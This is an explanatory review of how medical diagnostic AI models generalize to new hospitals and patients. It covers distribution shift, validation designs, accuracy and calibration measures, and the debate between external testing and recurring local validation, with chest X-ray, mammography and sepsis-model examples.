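# How well medical AI models work at new hospitals and on new patients, and how common and rare diseases are tested separately

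## What changes between hospitals, and how diagnostic accuracy is scored

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a written case history, and returns a score for one or more diseases. Developers build these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores fit the diagnoses in many past cases. To estimate how the model will do on future patients, developers test it on cases they kept out of the training. These cases usually come from the same hospitals as the training cases. Other hospitals have different equipment and patients, and sometimes different criteria for what counts as a case of the disease, so a model's accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data (the training hospitals) may be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

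Much of the research on this problem concerns chest X-rays, because a few institutions have released large collections of them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes four that most recent studies use: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California, ChestX-ray14 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. The smallest holds about 112,000 images and the largest about 377,000, but each comes from a single institution.

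### One model at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on the NIH collection and then ran them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The example here is the older of the two designs, a convolutional network called DenseNet-121.

The labels for the NIH images came from a text-processing program, not from a new diagnosis of each image. The program searched the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, including pneumonia, fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), and labeled each X-ray accordingly. The researchers trained the network on these labels to return one score per finding for any new image. They then used a separate part of the NIH data to choose a threshold for each finding, and the model flags an X-ray when its score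 exceeds that threshold. They kept the same thresholds when they moved the model to Stanford and Hanoi.

The images themselves differed. At the NIH, 62% of the test X-rays were posteroanterior views, in which the beam passes from back to front, usually with the patient standing. The rest were anteroposterior views, which staff often take of patients too ill to stand and which make the heart look larger. Every image from Hanoi was posteroanterior, while 84% of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view were anteroposterior. Institutions also differ in their scanners, exposure settings and the processing they apply before releasing images, and most public collections do not document these details, as Rafferty and Rajan point out.

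The patients differed too. Their median age was 48 at the NIH, 62 at Stanford and 52 in Hanoi, although the Stanford and Hanoi figures come from incomplete records. Prevalence, the share of a population or test set that has the disease, also differed. Edema was present in 2% of the NIH test images and 17% of Stanford's. An enlarged heart was present in 2% of the test images at the NIH, 31% at Stanford and 10% in Hanoi. Because the test images were selected, these rates may differ from those among the hospitals' own patients.

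Finally, the sites labelled their images differently. At Stanford and Hanoi, panels of three or five radiologists labelled each image by consensus. The NIH labels came from software that extracts findings from written reports, and such software makes mistakes with negation and uncertainty. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the labelling program recorded as pneumonia. Differences in labelling, as well as in patients, can therefore raise or lower a model's score at a new hospital.

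### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe these differences with a joint distribution. Let *x* stand for the image and *y* for the disease, with *y* = 1 if the patient has it and *y* = 0 if not. P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of image and diagnosis at a particular hospital. It factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) describes how often different images occur, and P(y) is the prevalence of the disease. P(y|x) is the probability of disease given the image, which a diagnostic model is meant to estimate, and P(x|y) describes how images of sick and healthy patients look. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(x,y) in the training data and the one where the model is used. Three kinds of shift matter most because they call for different remedies.

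In a shift in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but any given image still carries the same probability of disease. For example, a hospital with older patients takes more X-rays that show aged lungs and bones, but a given shadow on a given chest means the same as before. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, observe that a model remains valid under such a change, provided the training data included enough patients like the new ones. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, also list a change of scanner under covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues put it in a separate category, acquisition shift, because the new scanner produces a different image of the same anatomy. The separate category seems safer, because if one scanner renders healthy lung as dark as another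 renders diseased lung, the same pixels no longer carry the same probability of disease.

*A shift in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed.* The disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Pneumonia in winter is a simple case. This goes by the names of label shift and prevalence shift. P(y|x) changes as well, but in a way that Bayes' rule fully determines:

new odds of disease = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

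where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who knows both prevalences can correct the model's probabilities without labelling a single new image. The rule depends on the disease causing the appearance of the image, so that the appearance stays put when the number of cases changes. Castro and colleagues call such tasks anticausal, and give skin lesions with a biopsy result as an example.

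A shift in P(y|x) that prevalence does not explain is usually called *concept shift*. The same image would receive a different diagnosis. For example, one centre may have senior radiologists label its scans while another uses trainees, or two countries may grade a disease on slightly different scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except relabelling some of the data, because one cannot tell from the images which rule the new hospital follows.

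Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with chest X-rays is of this last kind. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained models on several public collections and tested each model on the others' images. Enlarged hearts, edema and fluid around the lungs transferred well, while "infiltration", a vaguer term, transferred worst. Over half of the findings transferred well while the others gave highly variable results, a pattern they argue would not appear if only the images had changed. They conclude that the labels had shifted. The comparison alone can't prove this, because the collections also differed in scanners and patients, but the researchers had more direct evidence. Other projects had relabelled NIH images, and the new labels agreed poorly with the old ones. For pneumonia, the F1 score (a measure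 of overlap between two sets of positive labels, from 0 to 100%) was only 10%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers name a model's output after its source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", so that doctors don't assume it matches their own definition of the disease.

P(x|y) can change as well. Tumours may look different in another population, or one hospital may see patients at a later stage of the disease. The patients without the disease matter as much as those with it, because pneumonia is easier to tell from a clear chest than from heart failure. Researchers call the make-up of the patients tested the case mix, which includes their age, the severity of their illness and the conditions that resemble the target disease.

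### Ways of holding data back

Developers usually divide their data into a training set, a second set for choosing settings and thresholds, and a test set for the final score. Machine-learning researchers call the second set the validation set, but medical statisticians use "validation" for the final test, which often causes confusion. How developers separate the test set from the rest of the data determines what its score estimates.

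Developers can hold back images at random for testing, but one patient often has several images. The NIH test set in the study by Chapagai and colleagues contained 21,834 X-rays of 6,161 people, an average of between three and four each. If a person's images are split between the training and test sets, the model can score well by picking up on that person's ribs or pacemaker. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. The score then measures how the model does on further images of partly familiar people, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

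Holding back all of a patient's data for testing prevents that leakage. Rafferty and Rajan divided each of their four collections this way, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and no patient in more than one part. This gives an in-distribution test, which estimates accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals and period. Leakage can still occur if developers check the test set repeatedly while improving a model, because they gradually fit the model to it.

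A third option is to train on earlier years and test on later ones. This tests whether the model keeps working at the training hospitals as equipment, staff and patients change. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* uses this design instead of random splits because it is closer to real use, where a model is always used on patients who arrive after its training. Methodologists disagree about how strong this test is. The systematic review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* accepts a split by time as a type of external validation but excludes random splits, calling them weak and inefficient. Another review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, rates validation on a later period as weak.

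Finally, developers can hold back whole hospitals and test the model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. This is an external test in the strict sense used here, and it is the only one of the four designs that gives direct evidence about how a model will work at a new hospital. Developers with data from several hospitals can leave out each one in turn and train on the others. Even then, the score reflects only the hospitals whose data were available.

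### Measures of accuracy

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four groups: sick and flagged, sick and not flagged, healthy and flagged, or healthy and not flagged. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is calculated without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change it, even though doing so can put every patient below the threshold.

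At Stanford, the convolutional network's average AUC over the eight findings that the two sites shared fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the threshold from Maryland, its sensitivity for edema fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, meaning it flagged only one of the 121 X-rays with edema. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it still usually ranked patients with edema above those without it, but almost all of their scores fell below the threshold. In Hanoi, the average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, and Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels there are a likely reason.

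Thresholds set at one hospital can also flag too many patients at another. Rafferty and Rajan trained a ResNet50 network on the NIH collection, fixed its thresholds there, and applied it to the Boston images. Averaged over six labels, sensitivity rose from 81% to 99.9% while specificity fell from 76% to 0.1%, so the model flagged nearly everyone. In this case the ranking also got worse, with an AUC of 0.664 on the Boston images against 0.914 on the NIH images.

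Doctors looking at a flagged X-ray need another number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose two hospitals each use a model on 10,000 patients, and its sensitivity and specificity are 90% at both. Pneumonia has a prevalence of 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) recorded these prevalences in X-rays from a New York hospital and from the NIH, respectively, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

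| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 3,420 | 120 |
| Of these, flagged | 3,078 | 108 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 6,580 | 9,880 |
| Of these, flagged | 658 | 988 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 10% |

About four in five flags are correct at the first hospital, but only one in ten at the second. The model is the same at both, and so is its AUC, which measures how well it separates sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The effect is just as large for real models. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) recalculated the positive predictive value of its model's recommendations to take a needle sample from a thyroid nodule. The value rose from 29% to 95% as the assumed share of cancers increased from 5% to 70%.

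Such calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, but a change in case mix can change both, along with the AUC. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. Models had lower AUCs among patients in whom the finding was already likely. When they matched or reweighted patients so that the earlier records no longer helped predict the finding, performance dropped. Part of a good overall AUC can therefore come from easy comparisons between people who were plainly ill beforehand and people who were not.

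The last measure is calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20 of them have it. A change in prevalence can easily make a model poorly calibrated, even when it still ranks patients just as well. By the odds rule above, an image that correctly gets a 50% probability where prevalence is 34.2% should get about 2% where prevalence is 1.2%.

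Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing prevalence on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then drew test sets in which the largest class was up to ten times as common as the smallest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones. Accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right) and F1 also moved away from their original values, whereas the AUC did not depend on prevalence. A correction that used only an estimate of the new prevalence kept the calibration error near zero. It worked because the experiment changed only prevalence, whereas a real move between hospitals usually changes other things too. Among 53 publications that used the same data, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned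 recalibrating.

Practice on thresholds varies. Rafferty and Rajan kept theirs fixed because they judged that hospitals can rarely recalibrate a model that comes from elsewhere. For software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the World Health Organization advises each programme to set its own threshold and monitor the results, a step it loosely calls "local calibration". The Stop TB Partnership warns that a score of 30 from one product does not imply the same likelihood of tuberculosis as a 30 from another, and that no single threshold gives the same results across products, software versions and uses.

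Doctors commonly call a disease rare when it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, although other definitions exist. A single average over all patients can hide how well a model does on rare diseases, because nearly all the cases are of common ones.

Researchers disagree about what would show that a model is reliable. Some want every model to pass a test at hospitals it has not seen before anyone relies on it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that success at one outside hospital is little guarantee of success at the next, and that each hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. Others expect the gap in performance between hospitals to close as developers train on larger and more varied data, especially with foundation models, which learn from broad collections before being adapted to a particular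 diagnosis. These views differ on whether results at one new hospital carry over to another, and on whether more varied training data can make up for differences in how hospitals label disease. Researchers also disagree about whether one overall score is enough or whether common and rare diseases each need their own.

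## The case for testing every model at hospitals it has not seen

A model can do well on held-back patients from its training hospitals because it has learned what the disease looks like, or because it has learned something that merely goes along with the diagnosis there, such as a portable scanner used for the sickest patients. An in-distribution test can't distinguish these cases, because the held-back patients went through the same scanners and labelling process as the training patients. At a hospital that supplied no training data, the disease is the same but local habits differ, so a model that learned the disease should keep most of its accuracy, while one that learned the habits should lose it. On this view, every diagnostic model should pass an external test before anyone relies on it.

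*TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing clinical AI, calls testing at new hospitals "a primary safety requirement" and asks for separate results from each hospital, since a pooled average can hide a hospital where the model fails. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers who work on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) now consider external tests essential. They have tested some of their recent foundation models on 10 or 11 outside datasets.

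An in-distribution test cannot reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing, however many patients it includes. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can be a sign of this problem but doesn't prove it, since case mix and labelling differ too. A model that succeeds at one new hospital may still fail at the next.

### Three designs

To test a model externally, the developers first freeze it, including the image preparation steps and the threshold for flagging a patient. The developers, or preferably an independent team, then gather scans from an outside hospital. Ideally they include everyone who had the scan over some period, since hand-picked cases tend to be clearer than ordinary ones. Doctors establish each patient's diagnosis without seeing the model's output. The team then runs the model and compares its AUC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration with the in-distribution results.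 If the developers adjust the model after seeing the scores, a fair test of the new version requires another hospital.

The number of sick patients limits what such a test can show. If the model flags a share *s* of *n* sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a model detects 90 of 100 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 84% to 96%, which is too wide to detect a fall of five points. Narrowing the margin of error to three points takes about 400 sick patients.

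In leave-one-hospital-out testing, developers with data from five hospitals train a model on A, B, C and D and test it on E. They then train a new model from scratch on A, B, C and E, test it on D, and continue until each hospital has been left out once. In every round they must repeat all the choices that depend on data, including the threshold, or information from the left-out hospital will leak into the model. The spread of the five scores gives some idea of how much accuracy depends on the hospital. But each score comes from a slightly different model, so the scores describe the method of building models more than any one model that a hospital could install.

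Medical statisticians extend this rotation into a method called internal-external validation. They combine the hospitals' scores in a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates the average score and how much the true score varies between hospitals. If the variation is acceptable, they train a final model on the data from all five hospitals, which is more varied than the data used for any of the five trial models. However, nobody has tested the final model at a new hospital, and hospitals that pool their data for research may have similar equipment and expertise, so supporters of external testing would still want a test at a hospital outside the group.

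All of these designs are uncommon in some fields. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviews 264 studies of models that recognize Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, brain scans, handwriting and other data. Only 20 included an external test. Twelve of these tests used an independent group of patients or an independent dataset, and six held out one site, language or dataset at a time. One used a different site within the same research consortium, and one moved the model from one disorder to another.

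### How much accuracy models lose

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested deep-learning algorithms for reading medical images on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The reviewers looked for study features associated with larger losses and found none. This is perhaps the best argument for testing every model, because nobody could have identified the models that would lose the most from their published descriptions.

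The other review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (RAISE) by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), covered 535 radiology studies from 2015 to 2019, and 77 of them allowed a comparison of internal and external performance. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The fall was 10% or less in 60 of the 77 studies and larger in the other 17 (22%). That is close to the 24% with substantial losses in the review by Yu and colleagues, although the periods overlap and the two reviews probably share some studies. The 6% is a rough figure because it averages different measures of performance, and many of the reviewed studies were about outlining organs or tumours on a scan, not diagnosis.

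The models in both reviews are now old. Reviews from 2026 show similar losses in more recent work, though much of it still uses small models. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) pooled studies of models that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery will clear a tumour of the esophagus. These models forecast rather than diagnose, but the problem of moving between hospitals is the same. Pooled sensitivity was 0.77 in internal tests and 0.73 in external ones. Between 2019 and 2026, AUCs rose slightly in internal tests and drifted down in external ones. Better scores at the training hospitals clearly did not bring better scores elsewhere, though the trend doesn't show that models got worse, because each year's figures come from different studies.

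In the Parkinson's studies, some models kept their accuracy on external data and others lost much of it. Only ten of the 20 external tests could be compared directly with an internal result, and performance fell in eight and rose in two. One model that reads electrical activity in the brain was 99.7% accurate on internal data and 99.9% on external data. Another, which combines several kinds of data, was 97.5% accurate on internal data and about 96% on each of two external datasets. But a brain-scan model lost 29 percentage points of accuracy on scans from another dataset, and a voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The AUC of a model based on body fluids fell from 0.83 to 0.72 on patients from the University of Pennsylvania. Pinto Neto and Pinho caution that some of the successes came from very small test sets, with as few as 42 scans.

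Sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions, as they did when Rafferty and Rajan applied their thresholds in Boston. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* (2026) covers models for detecting high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. In one model's external test, sensitivity rose from 81.0% to 93.9% while specificity fell from 79.6% to 58.7%.

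### A small average loss and a wide range

*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies of models that detect lupus, an autoimmune disease that can damage many organs, or its effects on the kidneys and nervous system. Pooled sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in the nine with external tests, so on average it was almost as high for new patients.

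The 95% confidence interval around the external average ran from 0.77 to 0.96. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true sensitivity in a new, similar study should fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. In simplified form the two intervals are:

confidence interval = average ± *t* × SE

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true results across studies, and *t* is a multiplier of about 2 that is larger when there are few studies. (Statisticians usually do these calculations on a log-odds scale and convert back, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1.) Adding studies shrinks SE, which narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't reduce τ, so the prediction interval stays wide.

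Someone who wants to know how the field is doing can look at the average and conclude that internal scores are only slightly too high, but a hospital about to buy one model needs the prediction interval. For lupus, that interval runs from missing one patient in 100 to missing 68. Suppose that ten models each lose two points of sensitivity when they move to a new hospital, while in another group of ten, nine lose nothing and one loses 20. The average loss is two points in both groups. Subtracting two points from the internal score gives the right sensitivity for every model in the first group, but in the second group the result is two points too low for nine models and 18 points too high for the tenth.

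The lupus interval overstates the effect of changing hospitals. It covers different models doing different tasks, and part of its width comes from having only nine studies. The prediction interval for sensitivity was already wide, at 0.56 to 0.99, across all 29 studies, most of which had no external test. The internal and external averages also come from different models, so the difference between them isn't the loss for any one model. Wang and colleagues also counted tests on later patients from the same place as external, which is looser than the definition used here. The comparisons in the Parkinson's review are better evidence because each tests one study's approach on both its own data and outside data, but there are only ten.

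Reviews often also report I², which estimates the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance. This statistic can make results look more consistent than they are. For external sensitivity in the lupus review it was 38%, which the reviewers' scale classes as low. Small studies produce so much chance variation that I² can stay low even when the true results differ widely, so Wang and colleagues relied on the prediction interval instead.

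### A marketed product on three mammography machines

Commercial products have usually been trained on more data than research models, so they are a harder test of the claim that accuracy can fail to carry over to new hospitals. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss breast-screening programme. The images came from women aged 50 to 69 who attended six sites in 2022 and 2023. Between them the sites used three types of machine, made by Siemens, Philips and GE. The researchers counted a cancer as present if screening found it or doctors diagnosed it within the following year, which gave 130 cancers.

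They first chose a single threshold, 23, that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity over all the images. Then they chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| **One threshold (23)** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
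| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the single threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images. It generally gave those images much lower scores, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. An iCAD executive told them that the company had trained the program on about six million images from more than 100 sites in the United States and Europe, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If the researchers had tested the program only at sites with Siemens machines, they would have measured a sensitivity of 90.5% and would not have found the problem with Philips images.

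Separate thresholds recovered part of the loss and cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. Blum and colleagues still consider performance on the Philips machine poor and suggest that some programmes may need to stop using AI on certain machines. The evidence for this last step is thin. The program still missed eight of the 35 cancers, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from about 60% to 90%. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used for scoring, which tends to make results look better than they are.

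Another product's performance varied between hospitals at the threshold its maker had set. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) tested a chest X-ray program against CT scans at four centres in two countries. Its sensitivity for fluid around the lungs ranged from 69% to 91% between centres. The positive predictive value ranged from 14% to 89%, partly because the prevalence ranged from 4% to 33%. Sensitivity for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, ranged from 43% to 86%, but one centre had only 14 cases and the difference between centres was not statistically significant.

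Marketed products do worse in independent tests than research models do in their developers' own studies on some tasks but not on others. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) found a pooled sensitivity of 0.77 for commercial products and 0.88 for other models. The reviewers classed every test of a commercial product as external because people other than the developers ran it. For bleeding inside the skull, however, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) found a sensitivity of 0.899 for commercial systems and 0.890 for research algorithms, and the commercial systems also had higher specificity. Neither review compared the two groups on the same patients.

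### From one part of the world to another

Moving a model to another country can change the patients, the equipment and the way staff record data at once. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study of a model that estimates health risks in pregnancy from measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and blood glucose. The researchers trained the model on Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. With the threshold set for 80% specificity, its sensitivity fell from 95.7% to 74.5%.

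The model's probabilities worsened more than its ranking of patients. The average gap between predicted risk and the observed frequency of high-risk patients grew from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. A hospital could partly narrow this gap by recalibrating the model, but recalibration would do little for the third of patients with the highest blood glucose. Among them the AUC was only 0.581 (confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), so the model may have been no better than guessing. Two thirds of the lower-risk women in this group got a false alarm. The study can't separate the effect of the country from that of the hospitals. AUCs in Nigeria also varied from 0.816 to 0.920 depending on the training dataset.

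Other models have performed well at new hospitals. EchoNet-LVH examines heart ultrasounds for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which deposits of abnormal protein thicken and stiffen the heart muscle. *International Validation of Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Amyloid Detection Algorithm* (2025) reports strong performance in health systems in several countries, consistent across ultrasound manufacturers and patient characteristics, with some variation between sites. Its developers had included comparison patients with equally thick heart walls in the training data, so that the model could not succeed by measuring thickness alone. Supporters of external testing value such successes as much as the failures, because a test that every model failed would not help anyone choose between models.

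### Publication bias and easy test sets

The published losses may be a poor sample of the real ones. Kelly and colleagues suspected that their review found so many small losses because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with good results to be published more often. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) adds that groups with stronger models may be more inclined to seek an external test. Only 18.8% of the studies it covered included one. If either suspicion is right, the typical loss is larger than the reviews suggest, which strengthens the case for testing. The bias may run the other way when outsiders test a commercial product, since a failure makes a more interesting paper. Either bias makes the averages less useful as forecasts, so a hospital has more reason to ask for results on the particular model it wants. Kelly and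 colleagues recommend that researchers register their studies in advance, so that unfavourable results are harder to leave unpublished.

A harder objection is that an outside dataset can be easier than the original one, so a model that passes on it may still fail in ordinary practice. In the RAISE review, 60 of the 169 studies with external tests used public data, which are convenient but may contain a selected set of patients. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review on an eye cancer, describes a model whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic, possibly because the two groups differed in how often the disease developed. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues moved from Maryland to Hanoi also scored higher in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. Yu and colleagues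 advise caution whenever the external score is higher, since leakage or unrepresentative patients may explain it. They also note that external test sets are usually smaller than the original ones, which makes their results more subject to chance.

Supporters of external testing reply that the remedy is a better external test. The brain tumour review recommends that researchers state what kind of external test they ran, because testing on a second public dataset gives weaker evidence than testing on patients from several working hospitals. Researchers can also report the case mix, and compare the model with doctors on the same patients to see whether the cases were unusually easy or hard. In the Swiss study, the radiologists' sensitivity was 94.3% on the Philips images and 83.8% on the Siemens images, so the Philips cancers do not seem to have been harder to see. This check is imperfect, because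 most of the cancers were counted only after the radiologists had found them.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

According to *TRIAGE*, the two main reporting guidelines for diagnostic models, TRIPOD-AI and STARD-AI, require researchers to describe clearly where their data came from, how they validated the model, and the conditions under which their claims about accuracy apply. This makes a missing external test easy to spot, but a study can meet these requirements without running one.

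Pinto Neto and Pinho adapted PROBAST, a checklist for grading evidence, to rate any study without an external test at high risk of bias. Under this rule, 259 of their 264 studies were at high risk. Without it, 215 still were, most often because the study had too few patients for the model. The researchers prefer to keep the two findings separate because a careful study at one hospital has a different weakness from a careless study. A newer version of the checklist, PROBAST+AI, also assesses external evaluation in a separate part.

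Regulators have asked for independent test data but have not said how many outside hospitals it should come from. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which are not legally binding. One is that developers should keep training and test data independent, with the site listed as a possible source of dependence. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, argues that regulators too readily accept accuracy on a fixed test set as evidence of benefit and should make validation in clinical use a condition of approval.

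Companies can get a model approved without publishing the information a hospital would need to judge the evidence for itself. ProFound AI carries the CE mark, which permits its sale in Europe, but its maker, iCAD, has published no detailed account of the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any of the six Swiss sites had supplied images to iCAD, or how many of iCAD's six million images came from Philips machines.

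## The case for each hospital testing the model on its own patients

A hospital choosing a model usually has to judge it by results from other hospitals, but those results vary too much to predict well how the model will perform on its own patients. Youssef and colleagues therefore want each hospital to test the model locally before using it and at intervals afterwards, which they call recurring local validation. In the shorter version of their argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), they ask hospitals to rely on these tests instead of external ones.

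Companies sell the same model to hospitals in many countries, while researchers often choose outside datasets because the data are easy to get. The patients in an external test may therefore be unlike those at any hospital that buys the model. Many models also use what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, which describe how staff deliver care. For example, a model that predicts which patients will return after discharge may depend on when local staff tend to send people home. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they argue, one would have to ask how. Models that read only an X-ray depend less on local practice, though the Swiss mammography study showed that a change of machine can affect them too. Youssef and colleagues also point out that staff at different hospitals act differently on the same alert, so a hospital can't tell from accuracy figures elsewhere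 whether a model will help its patients.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no model is permanently validated, because patients differ between places, staff measure things differently, and both change over time. They describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, depending on the clinician. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this item therefore receives different information depending on who fills in the form. Unlike Youssef and colleagues, Van Calster and colleagues want more external tests at many hospitals, as well as a local test before use. Good results from dozens of varied hospitals would reassure them but would not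 guarantee success at the next one.

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that a model should be tested where it will be used. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from a Manchester hospital. If only British hospitals are going to use it, a test in Australia and New Zealand is of little value, however well the model does there. If a London hospital wants to use it, someone has to test it in London, even though the model hasn't changed.

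This rule can also make an external test unnecessary. If a hospital builds a model from a large sample of its own patients and uses it only on them, Sperrin and colleagues think a careful internal test may be enough. Supporters of external testing would object that such a test can't reveal whether the model relies on local habits. Relying on them does little harm to accuracy while the model stays at one hospital, but the habits can change when the hospital buys a new scanner. Sperrin and colleagues accept that there is always some gap in time between testing a model and using it.

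### The Epic sepsis model

A common example in this debate is a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released it in 2018. Every 15 minutes the program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and uses a penalty to keep the weights small. Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, although Youssef and colleagues put the lower end at 0.73.

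Researchers at Michigan then tested the program on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The program's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the program raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The program missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). It also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

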